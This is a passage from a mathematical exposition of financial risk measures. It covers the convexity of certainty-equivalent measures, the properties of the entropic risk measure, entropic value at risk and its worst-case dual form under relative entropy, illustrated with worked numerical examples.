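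The statements are compatible because they cover different ranges of outcomes. Bäuerle and Rieder allow all bounded positions, including ones with losses of any size. If every outcome is positive, a concave tolerance can increase with the outcome and stay positive. The tolerance is x for the logarithm, 2x for the square root and x/(1 − p) for any power utility with p below 1. These tolerances are all linear, and therefore concave, so the transforms give convex measures on positive outcomes.

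Power and logarithmic utilities also allow a proof by scaling, in which multiplication takes the place of adding cash. Suppose two positive positions X and Y have certainty equivalents p and q. Then X/p and Y/q both have a certainty equivalent of 1. By quasi-convexity of the risk, any weighted average of these two has a certainty equivalent of at least 1. The position

(λX + (1−λ)Y)/(λp + (1−λ)q)

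is one of these averages, with weight λp/(λp + (1−λ)q) on X/p. Scaling back up shows that λX + (1−λ)Y has a certainty equivalent of at least λp + (1−λ)q. The 2026 paper extends this reasoning to certainty equivalents that depend on information received before the payoff.

Holding both positions in full gives X + Y, which is twice their equal average. By scaling, the certainty equivalent of X + Y under these utilities is at least p + q. Hennessy and Lapan prove the same inequality for every concave utility whose relative risk aversion, xA(x), never increases with wealth.

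A logarithmic transform can be used for positions with losses if we add initial wealth w to the position, as before. The measure is then convex on all positions that lose less than w. This domain is reasonable for an investor who buys assets without borrowing, but less suitable for a bank whose losses can exceed its capital, since a supervisor most needs to measure those losses.

When gains have no upper limit, a positive concave risk tolerance can't fall as wealth rises, so absolute risk aversion can't rise. But cash subadditivity requires that absolute risk aversion never fall as wealth rises. A smooth certainty-equivalent measure that is both convex and cash-subadditive on such a range must therefore have constant absolute risk aversion, which leaves only the exponential case and the mean.

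A limit on gains allows other transforms. For outcomes below 1, the quadratic penalty f(x) = (1 − x)² has tolerance 1 − x, which is positive and concave, and the risk is √E[(1 − X)²] − 1. *Portfolio optimization with two quasiconvex risk measures* (2020) uses a shifted and rescaled version of this penalty, with a constant value for all outcomes above 1. If the certainty equivalent is the least sure payoff with the same penalty, the risk becomes

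√E[max(1 − X, 0)²] − 1.

This measure is convex on all bounded positions, although f is neither linear nor exponential. This doesn't contradict the general result, because f is no longer strictly decreasing. Every sure gain of 1 or more has risk −1, so the bound on ρ_f(X + m) + m fails as m grows. The drawback is that increasing a gain beyond 1 doesn't lower the measured risk.

### Does diversification require convexity?

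Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues hold that the diversification principle amounts only to quasi-convexity. If so, convexity adds a requirement about the numerical scale, and the two-exponential example suggests that this requirement need not be related to diversification. In that example, X and X − 4 differ by a sure amount, so neither hedges the other. De Giorgi and Mahmoud describe diversification as a choice between equally ranked assets, and these two aren't equally ranked.

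The excess over the average risk was only 0.016 in that example, but it can be much larger. Suppose that a loss counts ten times as much as a gain, with f(x) = −x for gains and −10x for losses. In two equally likely states, a position that pays (2, 0) has risk −1 and one that pays (0, −2) has risk 1. A mix of half of each pays (1, −1) and has risk 0.45, but if the measure were convex, the mix's risk would be at most the average, 0. The measure is still quasi-convex, and the two positions again differ only by a sure amount.

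The numerical scale matters when risks are added together. Suppose a group has two subsidiaries, and the supervisor sets the capital of each with the two-exponential measure. If one holds X and the other X − 4, the group needs 0.619 + 4.662 ≈ 5.281 in capital. If each holds half of both positions, the group needs 2 × 2.656 ≈ 5.311. Averaging the positions leaves the group's total payoff unchanged but raises its capital requirement.

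Ararat and colleagues study a related condition called natural quasi-convexity, for risks that a supervisor assesses after some news has arrived. For every X, Y and λ, there must be a weight μ between 0 and 1 such that

ρ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ μρ(X) + (1−μ)ρ(Y).

If the risk is a single number, this is the same as quasi-convexity, because μ can put all the weight on the larger risk. Once news arrives, however, the risk depends on it, and the same μ must work for all possible news.

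The two-exponential measure fails this test as well. Suppose that good or bad news arrives before the toss that decides X. One portfolio becomes X after good news and X − 4 after bad news, and the other does the reverse. Half of each is X − 2 in both cases, with risk 2.656. A suitable μ would have to satisfy

0.619μ + 4.662(1−μ) ≥ 2.656 and 4.662μ + 0.619(1−μ) ≥ 2.656.

The left-hand sides sum to 5.281 and the right-hand sides to 5.312, so no μ satisfies both. Ararat and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, natural quasi-convexity is equivalent to convexity for such measures. One condition is locality, which requires the risk after a piece of news to depend only on the payoffs still possible.

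Quasi-convexity therefore seems sufficient for an investor who only ranks portfolios. A supervisor who adds capital requirements across firms, or compares them across future events, has good reason to ask for convexity. If losses and gains can be of any size, the only convex certainty equivalents are the exponential one and the mean.

The supervisor can keep another convex penalty by using shortfall risk, the smallest amount of cash that brings the average penalty down to f(0). With the two-exponential penalty, which Wang and Yu use this way, the risks of X, X − 2 and X − 4 are 0.594, 2.594 and 4.594, so the risk of X − 2 equals the average of the other two. The resulting measure is convex and cash-additive, but it lacks the replacement property.

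## Properties of the entropic risk measure

Under the exponential penalty f(x) = exp(−γx), shortfall risk and the certainty-equivalent measure are the same number. A supervisor who accepts this penalty therefore doesn't have to choose between convexity and the replacement property. The result is the entropic risk measure with risk aversion γ > 0:

ρ_γ(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)].

Some papers use the reciprocal of this parameter. Barrieu and El Karoui (2007), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures*, use γ ln E[exp(−X/γ)], where γ is the risk tolerance and a higher value means less caution. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) multiplies by its parameter in the exponent, as in the formula above, but calls it "risk tolerance" even though a higher value makes the measure more cautious. Applying a formula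 to an even chance of winning or losing 1 shows which convention it follows. With a parameter of 10, the result is 0.931 if the parameter is the risk aversion and 0.050 if it is the risk tolerance.

Since γX must be a pure number, γ is measured per euro when X is in euros. Restating X in thousands of euros therefore requires multiplying γ by 1,000.

### Convexity from Hölder's inequality

For the exponential, a short direct proof of convexity replaces the general theory of risk tolerance. It uses Hölder's inequality, which for nonnegative random variables A and B and a weight λ between 0 and 1 reads

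E[A^λ B^(1−λ)] ≤ E[A]^λ E[B]^(1−λ).

To see why this holds, we can rescale A and B to each have mean 1, which changes both sides by the same factor. In every state, the weighted geometric mean A^λ B^(1−λ) is at most the weighted average λA + (1−λ)B, whose expectation is 1.

Now set A = exp(−γX) and B = exp(−γY). The product on the left becomes exp(−γ(λX + (1−λ)Y)), so taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives

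ρ_γ(λX + (1−λ)Y) ≤ λρ_γ(X) + (1−λ)ρ_γ(Y).

Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, derive convexity from the same inequality.

For weights strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only if A is a constant multiple of B, which means that X and Y differ by a sure amount. Otherwise, the risk of the weighted average is lower than the weighted average of the risks, even when the positions rise and fall together. Suppose one fair coin toss decides both a bet of 1 and a bet of 3. With γ = 1, their risks are 0.434 and 2.309, which average 1.372. Taking half of each gives a bet of 2, whose risk is only 1.325. It is lower because the risk of a bet grows faster than its size.

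### From expected loss to the worst case

A transform with higher absolute risk aversion never gives a lower risk, so ρ_γ(X) rises with γ, and it rises strictly unless X is a sure amount. When γ is close to zero, exp(−γX) is about 1 − γX, and the logarithm of its mean is about −γE[X]. The risk then approaches the expected loss. For large γ, let M be the largest possible loss and p its probability. The average penalty lies between p·exp(γM) and exp(γM), so

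M − (1/γ) ln(1/p) ≤ ρ_γ(X) ≤ M,

and the risk approaches M. Föllmer and Weber describe this limit as zero tolerance for losses. The next table compares the even bet with a rare loss.

| γ | Win or lose 1 | Lose 100 with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.172 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 93.1 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 99.3 |
| Limit at infinity | 1 | 100 |

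For the rare loss, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the risk by more than 180. The risk rises sharply near γ = 0.07, where the penalty exp(100γ) reaches about 1,000 and begins to more than offset the 1-in-1,000 probability.

### Mean, variance and skewness

For small γ, a series shows which features of a distribution matter. Write X as its mean μ plus a deviation D with mean zero and variance σ². Then

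E[exp(−γD)] = 1 + γ²σ²/2 − γ³E[D³]/6 + γ⁴E[D⁴]/24 − …

Taking the logarithm with ln(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + …, dividing by γ and restoring the mean gives

ρ_γ(X) = −μ + (γ/2)σ² − (γ²/6)κ₃ + (γ³/24)κ₄ − …,

where κ₃ = E[D³] and κ₄ = E[D⁴] − 3σ⁴. Statisticians call μ, σ², κ₃, κ₄ and the later coefficients the cumulants of X. *Multi-Moments Method for Portfolio Management* points out that the cumulants after the variance measure how far a distribution departs from the normal one.

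The third cumulant is negative when large losses are more extreme than large gains. It has a minus sign in front of it, so a negative value raises the risk. Here are three lotteries with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Lottery | Risk, γ = 0.1 | Risk, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 with probability 10%, otherwise win ⅓ | 0.055 | 0.976 |
| Win or lose 1 with equal chance | 0.050 | 0.434 |
| Win 3 with probability 10%, otherwise lose ⅓ | 0.046 | 0.232 |

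At γ = 0.1 the variance accounts for most of the risk, while at γ = 1 the first lottery has more than four times the risk of the last.

The series is unreliable for large γ. For the even bet, it begins γ/2 − γ³/12 and converges only when γ is below π/2, about 1.57. At γ = 10, the first two terms sum to about −78, but the risk is 0.931.

For a normal profit, all cumulants after the variance are zero. Completing the square in the integral gives E[exp(−γX)] = exp(−γμ + γ²σ²/2), and hence

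ρ_γ(X) = −μ + γσ²/2

for every γ. On normal positions, the entropic measure is therefore the mean–variance rule familiar from portfolio theory. The two differ elsewhere. A lottery that pays 10 with probability 10 per cent and otherwise nothing can't lose money, but its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so with γ = 1 the mean–variance rule gives it a risk of 3.5. Its entropic risk is −0.105.

### Independent positions

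If X and Y are independent, the expectation of exp(−γX)·exp(−γY) is the product of the two expectations. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ρ_γ(X + Y) = ρ_γ(X) + ρ_γ(Y).

At γ = 1, two independent bets of 1 have a risk of 0.868, twice the risk of one.

Additivity means that a firm can assess a new position without knowing what else it holds, as long as the two are independent. Barrieu and El Karoui express the dependence on existing holdings through a price. Someone who already holds W will pay at most the amount π for X that leaves expected utility unchanged, which for exponential utility is

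π = ρ_γ(W) − ρ_γ(W + X).

Suppose W is a bet of 1 on a coin and γ = 1. The price of an independent bet of 1 is −0.434, as it would be for someone who holds nothing, so the holder wants to receive 0.434 for taking it on. The price of another bet of 1 on the same coin depends on W. The holder wants 0.891 for a bet on the same side and will pay 0.434 for a bet on the other side, which cancels W.

Föllmer and Knispel note in *Convex Risk Measures* that, because of additivity, the capital per policy stays at ρ_γ(X₁), above the expected loss, however many independent and identical policies an insurer sells. With γ = 1, a portfolio of 10,000 independent bets of 1 requires capital of about 4,338. The standard deviation of the total is only 100, so the requirement covers a loss of about 43 standard deviations, far more than a large insurer needs to stay solvent.

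Pooling does help when many people share the pool. If each person holds 1/n of each of n independent bets, additivity gives

ρ_γ((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n) = ρ_{γ/n}(X₁),

which approaches the expected loss as n grows. With 100 people and 100 bets, each person's risk falls from 0.434 to 0.005. The risks of the 100 people then add up to 0.5, but a single firm with γ = 1 that holds all the bets has a risk of 43.4.

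The convention with 1/γ suits such problems, because the risk tolerances of people who share a risk add up. Let two people have risk aversions γ₁ and γ₂, and define γ by 1/γ = 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂. Hölder's inequality with λ = γ/γ₁, applied to exp(−γ₁X) and exp(−γ₂Y), gives

ρ_γ(X + Y) ≤ ρ_{γ₁}(X) + ρ_{γ₂}(Y).

However two people divide a position, their combined risk is at least that of one person with their combined risk tolerance. They reach this minimum when each takes a share proportional to their own tolerance. For example, two people with γ = 1 who split a bet of 2 equally have a combined risk of 0.868, whereas one of them taking the whole bet would have a risk of 1.325.

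### The size of a position

Moving a factor k > 0 from the position to the parameter gives

ρ_γ(kX) = kρ_{kγ}(X).

Multiplying a position by k therefore multiplies the risk by k and also changes the risk aversion from γ to kγ, which is higher when k is above 1. At γ = 1, doubling the bet of 1 raises its risk from 0.434 to 1.325, more than twice as much. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also uses γ = 1 and k = 2 to show that the entropic measure isn't positively homogeneous, meaning it doesn't scale in proportion to the position. Coherence requires positive homogeneity, so the entropic measure is convex but not coherent.

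If a convex risk measure ρ gives a sure 0 a risk of 0, then ρ(kX) ≥ kρ(X) for every k above 1. This follows from convexity because X is an average of kX and 0 with weights 1/k and 1 − 1/k, so ρ(X) ≤ ρ(kX)/k. Laeven and Rosazza Gianin (2022), in *Quasi-Logconvex Measures of Risk*, consider this condition more natural in many cases than the stronger condition of proportionality, ρ(kX) = kρ(X), because of liquidity risk. A holder who has to sell a large position may not find enough buyers at the current price, so a position twice as large can be more than twice as risky.

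Föllmer and Weber make a related objection to coherence, that it makes every multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. Under the entropic risk measure with γ = 0.1, a normally distributed profit with mean 5 and standard deviation 10 has a risk of exactly 0, but doubling the position raises the risk to 10.

The liquidity argument shows why proportionality is a poor axiom, but it doesn't show that the entropic measure's surcharge for large positions is the right amount. The surcharge depends only on γ and the distribution of profits, so it is the same for a government bond with thousands of buyers as for a rarely traded loan with the same distribution.

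A surcharge for size also gives firms a reason to split up. A bank with a bet of 2 needs capital of 1.325 at γ = 1, but two subsidiaries with a bet of 1 each on the same coin need only 0.868 in total. The supervisor can prevent this by dividing the bank's risk tolerance between the subsidiaries. Each then has γ = 2 and needs 0.6625, which restores the total of 1.325.

### Heavy tails

Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The loss has a mean of 1.5 and a finite variance, but exp(γx) grows faster than any power of x, so the average penalty is infinite for every γ. Even a loss whose moments are all finite can have infinite entropic risk, as happens with the lognormal distribution, a common model of share prices. In that model, anyone who has sold a borrowed share and must buy it back later faces infinite entropic risk, no matter how small γ is.

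If the tail of a loss falls exponentially, its entropic risk is finite for small γ and infinite for large γ. For example, a loss that has an exponential distribution with mean 1 has risk −ln(1 − γ)/γ for γ below 1. The risk is 1.386 at γ = 0.5, 2.558 at γ = 0.9, and infinite for γ ≥ 1. Föllmer and Weber therefore take the natural domain of the entropic measures to be the positions for which E[exp(c|X|)] is finite for every c > 0.

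Capping the losses makes the risk finite, but its value then depends mainly on the cap. With γ = 1 and the power-law loss above, a cap at K gives a risk between K − 3 ln K and K. The risk is at least 86 for a cap of 100 and at least 979 for a cap of 1,000.

The infinite value is arguably correct for someone with exponential utility, who would not accept such a position for any sum. But the capital requirement then depends on assumptions about losses that may never have occurred, and a supervisor can't act on an infinite requirement.

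*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that risk measures that are monotone and additive over independent positions are weighted averages of entropic risk measures with different parameters. For example, the average of ρ_{0.1} and ρ_{10} is additive and gives the even bet of 1 a risk of 0.490. The paper also recounts a 2020 result by Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz that the mean is the only monotone and additive value if the domain includes every position with finite moments of all orders.

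*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) replaces monotonicity with aversion to mean-zero noise. If positions are only required to have a finite moment of some fixed order, two or higher, the mean–variance rule is then the only possibility. This rule isn't monotone, as the example of the lottery that can't lose showed. A finite measure for heavy-tailed positions therefore can't be additive, monotone and risk-averse all at once.

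### Choosing γ

The entropic risk of any uncertain position rises strictly with γ, so comparing one gamble with a sure loss is enough to determine γ. For example, if a manager considers an even chance of winning or losing 100 as bad as a sure loss of 10, then ln cosh(100γ)/γ = 10, which gives γ ≈ 0.00201.

The answer may not carry over to other amounts. With the same γ, an even chance of winning or losing 10,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about 9,656. Few people who would pay 10 to avoid the first bet would pay 9,656 to avoid this one. The measure therefore seems usable only for positions of roughly the size for which γ was chosen. A Value at Risk level of 5 per cent is also a choice, but it is a probability and means the same for positions of every size.

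It's also possible to report the value of γ at which a position becomes unacceptable. Föllmer and Weber describe an index of riskiness, proposed by Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano in 2008, which is the reciprocal of this critical risk aversion. For an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1, the critical γ solves

½exp(−2γ) + ½exp(γ) = 1.

The solution is the logarithm of the golden ratio, about 0.481, and the index is about 2.08. A firm with γ = 0.1 can accept the gamble without extra capital and scale it up by a factor of up to 4.8 before its risk becomes positive.

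The index ranks gambles without requiring a choice of γ, and it doubles when a gamble doubles. It doesn't give the amount of cash that would make an unacceptable position acceptable, so it isn't a capital requirement. A position with a negative mean has no critical value of γ, because its risk is positive for every γ > 0.

### Shortfall risk and the optimized certainty equivalent

The function ℓ(x) = f(−x) gives the penalty for a loss of x. The certainty-equivalent risk is the m that solves E[ℓ(−X)] = ℓ(m). Shortfall risk with the limit ℓ(0) is the m that solves E[ℓ(−X − m)] = ℓ(0).

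With ℓ(x) = exp(γx), the certainty equivalent m solves E[exp(−γX)] = exp(γm), and the shortfall risk m solves exp(−γm)E[exp(−γX)] = 1. Both equations give m = ρ_γ(X). If the limit on the average penalty is r instead of 1, shortfall risk becomes ρ_γ(X) − (ln r)/γ, which differs from the entropic risk by the same amount for every position.

*Capturing cash non-additivity and horizon risk via BSDEs and generalized shortfall* (2026) extends shortfall risk by letting cash enter in ways other than addition, and gives an exact condition for the resulting measure to equal a given certainty-equivalent measure.

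For the optimized certainty equivalent, the risk in terms of losses is

min over m of { m + E[ℓ(−X − m)] },

where m is the advance payment and ℓ penalizes what it leaves uncovered. For the exponential, *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* uses ℓ(x) = (exp(γx) − 1)/γ. This gives the minimum formula behind the concavity of the entropic measure on distributions, so the risk is again ρ_γ(X).

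For other penalties the three measures differ. Take ℓ(x) = exp(x) + exp(2x) and an even bet of 1, and write v = exp(−m). For shortfall risk, the equation is

v cosh 1 + v² cosh 2 = 2,

with solution v ≈ 0.552. The optimized certainty equivalent needs a penalty with value 0 and slope 1 at zero, so (ℓ(x) − 2)/3 replaces ℓ. The derivative with respect to m is then zero when v cosh 1 + 2v² cosh 2 = 3, which gives v ≈ 0.537 and an advance payment of 0.621. The average remaining penalty is −0.029.

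| Measure | Risk of winning or losing 1 |
|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 0.619 |
| Shortfall risk | 0.594 |
| Optimized certainty equivalent | 0.593 |

The normalization matters only for the optimized measure. If we subtracted 2 from ℓ but left its slope at 3, a sure payoff of 0 would have a risk of −0.557. With the normalization, the optimized measure never exceeds shortfall risk, because a holder who pays the shortfall risk in advance has an average remaining penalty of zero, and the best payment can do no worse.

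The mean–variance rule also belongs to this family. The Taylor series of the exponential penalty (exp(γx) − 1)/γ begins with x + γx²/2, and using only these two terms as the penalty gives exactly −μ + γσ²/2. The truncated penalty rises again for gains above 1/γ, so the rule can count a large gain as a risk.

A penalty function that is zero for gains and 20 times the loss for losses gives Average Value at Risk at the 5 per cent level. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (2025) reports Ben-Tal and Teboulle's result that an optimized certainty equivalent is coherent only if its utility function is piecewise linear, so one with exponential utility is not coherent.

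*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* characterizes the whole family by a property called fair-coin compensation, together with consistency with the convex order and the rule for sure amounts. Suppose two firms must take on two positions, and a fair coin toss determines which firm gets which. The firms may agree in advance on a payment that depends on the toss. Fair-coin compensation requires that the best such payment reduce each firm's risk to the average of the two original risks.

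Suppose the positions are a sure 0 and a sure loss of 2, and γ = 1. The coin raises each firm's entropic risk to 1.434, but if the lucky firm pays the other 1, both lose 1 for certain. In general, if the lucky firm pays half the difference between the two entropic risks, both outcomes of the coin are equally risky, and a mixture of equally risky lotteries has the same risk as each of them. The same payment can't always equalize the risks for two values of γ, so an average of two entropic measures can violate the property. Value at Risk violates it at every level.

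### Entropic value at risk

Optimizing over γ gives a measure that is coherent and asks the supervisor for a probability instead of a risk aversion. It starts from a bound on the probability of a large loss. Since exp(γ(−X − m)) is at least 1 whenever the loss is m or more,

P(−X ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(−γ(X + m))] = exp(γ(ρ_γ(X) − m)).

This is Chernoff's inequality. To keep the right-hand side at a chosen level α, such as 5 per cent, m must equal ρ_γ(X) + ln(1/α)/γ. Every γ gives a sufficient amount of capital, and entropic value at risk is the lowest of these amounts:

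EVaR_α(X) = inf over γ > 0 of { ρ_γ(X) + ln(1/α)/γ }.

Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced the entropic value-at-risk in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) as the tightest upper bound on Value at Risk and Average Value at Risk that can be obtained from the Chernoff inequality. Föllmer and Knispel call it the coherent entropic risk measure. "Entropic" refers to relative entropy, which describes how far one probability model lies from another and appears when one writes the risk measure as a worst case over models.

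Monotonicity and cash additivity carry over from ρ_γ. Replacing X by kX and substituting δ = kγ turns the expression in braces into k{ρ_δ(X) + ln(1/α)/δ}, so the measure scales in proportion to the position. The inequality for two people who share a risk supplies the rest. Since 1/γ = 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ there, adding ln(1/α)/γ to both sides gives

EVaR_α(X + Y) ≤ EVaR_α(X) + EVaR_α(Y),

and together with proportional scaling this implies convexity.

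For a normal profit, minimizing −μ + γσ²/2 + ln(1/α)/γ gives γ = √(2 ln(1/α))/σ and

EVaR_α(X) = −μ + σ√(2 ln(1/α)).

The next table uses α = 5 per cent.

| Loss | Value at Risk | Average Value at Risk | Entropic value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.645 | 2.063 | 2.448 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.996 | 3.996 | 5.744 |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x³ | 2.714 | 4.072 | Infinite |

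For the exponential loss, the best γ is about 0.83, so the measure is finite even though ρ_γ is infinite for γ ≥ 1. Its value v solves v − ln v = 1 + ln 20. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* uses the Lambert W function to solve such equations and gives explicit formulas for the exponential, Poisson, gamma and several other distributions. Before that paper, an explicit formula existed only for the normal distribution.

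Pooling independent positions reduces the capital required per position more under entropic value at risk than under the entropic measure. Föllmer and Knispel calculate that the capital per position for n independent copies exceeds the expected loss by about σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n), which falls to zero as n grows. For 100 independent bets of 1, entropic value at risk at 5 per cent is about 24.4 in total, compared with 43.4 for the entropic measure with γ = 1.

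Computation is also simple for independent positions, because the entropic risks inside the braces add up and only γ remains to be chosen. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) counts this as an advantage of the measure. Average Value at Risk, by contrast, requires the distribution of the whole sum.

One drawback is that the γ that attains the minimum changes with the position, so the measure does not correspond to a single utility function. For a normal profit, this γ falls as the standard deviation rises. Another drawback is that the chosen level is no longer the probability that losses exceed the capital. If the supervisor sets the level at 5 per cent, the capital for a normal profit with mean zero is 2.448 standard deviations, which covers all but 0.7 per cent of outcomes. And if the largest loss has a probability of at least α, the measure equals that loss, so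 a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 counts as much as losing 100 for certain. Average Value at Risk at the same level also has this last defect. The liquidity argument against proportional scaling applies to both measures.

For power-law losses, the exponential itself has to go. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, replace relative entropy with a family of related quantities, the Rényi entropies, and obtain coherent measures that are finite whenever the loss has a finite moment of order p. Zou (2026), in *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk*, gives a formula for computing them, which in terms of profits is

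min over t of { t + α^(−1/p) · E[max(−X − t, 0)^p]^(1/p) }.

With p = 1 this is Average Value at Risk, and a higher p puts more weight on the largest losses. For the power-law loss in the table, the measure is 4.07 with p = 1 and 5.13 with p = 2. For this loss, p can't go much higher because the third and higher moments are infinite.

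## The worst-case form

The entropic risk measure also equals the expected loss under a pessimistic probability model, minus a penalty for how far that model is from the reference model.

Let P be the reference model, which gives each state its usual probability. An alternative model Q may change these probabilities, but events that are impossible under P must stay impossible under Q. The density dQ/dP is the factor by which Q makes each state likelier. Relative entropy measures how far Q lies from P:

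H(Q, P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)].

It is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise. The second formula is

ρ_γ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[−X] − H(Q, P)/γ },

and its penalty term gives the entropic risk measure its name. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states the underlying result as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, under which ln E[exp(g)] is the supremum of E_Q[g] − H(Q, P) over all models. Setting g = −γX and dividing by γ gives the formula for risk.

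### Exponential tilting

For a bounded position, we can prove the formula by writing down the worst model. Let Q* have the density

dQ*/dP = exp(−γX)/E[exp(−γX)].

This change of probabilities, called exponential tilting, makes a state likelier the more the position loses in it. The denominator equals exp(γρ_γ(X)), so the logarithm of the density is −γX − γρ_γ(X). For any other model Q, ln(dQ/dP) is the sum of ln(dQ/dQ*) and ln(dQ*/dP). Taking expectations under Q gives

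H(Q, P) = H(Q, Q*) + γE_Q[−X] − γρ_γ(X),

which rearranges to

E_Q[−X] − H(Q, P)/γ = ρ_γ(X) − H(Q, Q*)/γ.

Relative entropy is never negative, so the left-hand side is at most ρ_γ(X), and it reaches this value only at Q = Q*.

For an even chance of winning or losing 1 with γ = 1, the tilted model gives the loss a probability of e/(e + 1/e) ≈ 0.881. The next table compares the tilted model with other models.

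| Probability of losing under Q | Expected loss | Relative entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.082 | 0.318 |
| 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.328 | 0.434 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The largest difference is the entropic risk found earlier, ln cosh 1 ≈ 0.434.

For a normal profit with mean μ and variance σ², tilting lowers the mean by γσ² and leaves the variance unchanged, so the expected loss rises to −μ + γσ². Subtracting the penalty H(Q*, P)/γ, which equals γσ²/2, gives −μ + γσ²/2, the mean–variance rule.

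The formula also shows why the entropic risk of a power-law loss is infinite. Suppose again that a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and let γ = 1. A model that follows P with probability ½ and otherwise draws from the losses above 1,000 has an expected loss of about 751 and a relative entropy of at most ½ ln(1,000³) ≈ 10.4. As the threshold rises above 1,000, the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to it, but the bound on the relative entropy grows only with its logarithm, so the expected loss minus the relative entropy has no upper limit.

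### γ as distrust of the model

The factor 1/γ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model P. When γ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the worst-case model stays close to P. When γ is large, the penalty is small, and the worst-case model puts nearly all its weight on the largest loss. A higher γ therefore represents more distrust of P.

Economists use the same formula for decisions under uncertain probabilities. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's "multiplier preferences", for example, subtract a multiple of relative entropy. According to *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023), these preferences are a special case of a theory that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini published in 2006. That theory also covers people who judge every option by the worst model in a fixed set, with no penalty on the models in that set.

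The certainty-equivalent formula for entropic risk describes someone who trusts P and has exponential utility, while the worst-case formula describes someone who distrusts P and cares only about expected profit. Both would rank all positions the same way, so we can't tell from someone's choices which description is right.

The second description gives a supervisor another way to judge a proposed γ, by asking whether the error in the worst model is plausible. For the even bet of 1, the coin in that model loses 55 per cent of the time at γ = 0.1 and 88 per cent at γ = 1. But the answer depends on the stake, because doubling the bet at γ = 1 raises the probability of losing to 98 per cent. The worst model also depends on which side of the bet somebody holds, so it doesn't represent a fixed belief about the coin. Bäuerle and Rieder describe the problem as a game against nature, in which nature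 is the second player and chooses the probabilities.

Entropic value at risk avoids the dependence on the stake by limiting relative entropy instead of charging for it:

EVaR_α(X) = sup of E_Q[−X] over all Q with H(Q, P) ≤ ln(1/α).

For any such Q and any γ, the entropic formula gives E_Q[−X] ≤ ρ_γ(X) + ln(1/α)/γ, and the infimum of the right-hand side over γ is the definition used earlier. For a normally distributed profit, the minimising γ satisfies γ²σ²/2 = ln(1/α), so the tilted model's relative entropy equals the limit and the model attains the supremum. The set of permitted models doesn't change when the position doubles, so the risk doubles. At the 5 per cent level, a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 counts as a certain loss because the model that makes the loss certain has a relative entropy of ln 20, which is exactly the limit.

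### Other convex transforms

For a general convex f, the charge for changing the model need not be a separate term. Let R(t, Q) be the lowest risk among positions whose expected loss under Q is t:

R(t, Q) = inf { ρ_f(Y) : E_Q[−Y] = t }.

Then

ρ_f(X) = sup over Q of R(E_Q[−X], Q).

Frittelli and Maggis (2010), in *Dual Representation of Conditional Quasiconvex Maps*, describe R(t, Q) as the reserve needed today under scenario Q to cover an expected future loss of t. Drapeau and Kupper say that R weights the models by their plausibility. They trace results of this form to Penot and Volle (1990), and credit Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues with proving that R is unique if it satisfies suitable conditions.

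One inequality follows directly from the definition. X is one of the positions with expected loss E_Q[−X], so R(E_Q[−X], Q) is at most ρ_f(X) for every Q. To prove the other inequality, we need to find a model Q under which no position with the same expected loss as X has a lower risk than X.

If f is differentiable and X is bounded, the required model has the density f′(X)/E[f′(X)]. Convexity means that f lies on or above its tangents, so for any position Y,

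E[f(Y)] ≥ E[f(X)] + E[f′(X)(Y − X)].

If X and Y have the same expected loss under this model, the last term is zero, so Y's average penalty, and hence its risk, is at least as high as X's. The worst model therefore weights each state by −f′(X). This weight is the marginal utility u′(X), the value of a little extra money in that state. For the exponential, the worst model is the tilted model Q*.

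The formula fails if f is not convex, as the earlier logistic example shows. The gambles (−4, 0) and (0, −4) each have a risk of 1.051, but holding half of each gives a sure loss of 2, which has a risk of 2. Under any Q, at least one of the two gambles has an expected loss of 2 or more. Adding cash to that gamble until its expected loss is exactly 2 can only lower its risk, so R(2, Q) is at most 1.051. The supremum over models is therefore also at most 1.051, which is below the sure loss's risk of 2.

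Under cash additivity, R separates into an expected loss and a penalty. If Y has expected loss t under Q, then Y + t has expected loss zero and a risk lower by exactly t. Hence

R(t, Q) = t − c(Q), where c(Q) = −R(0, Q).

For the entropic measure, c(Q) = H(Q, P)/γ. The position Y = −(1/γ) ln(dQ/dP) attains the infimum, up to an additive constant, because tilting P by Y gives Q.

### Two transforms without cash additivity

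The quadratic penalty f(x) = (1 − x)², for outcomes of at most 1, gives an R that does not separate. Write D for the density dQ/dP. A position Y with expected loss t under Q satisfies E[D(1 − Y)] = 1 + t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this expectation is at most √E[D²] · √E[(1 − Y)²]. The risk of Y is √E[(1 − Y)²] − 1, so for t > −1 the lowest possible risk is

R(t, Q) = (1 + t)/√E[D²] − 1,

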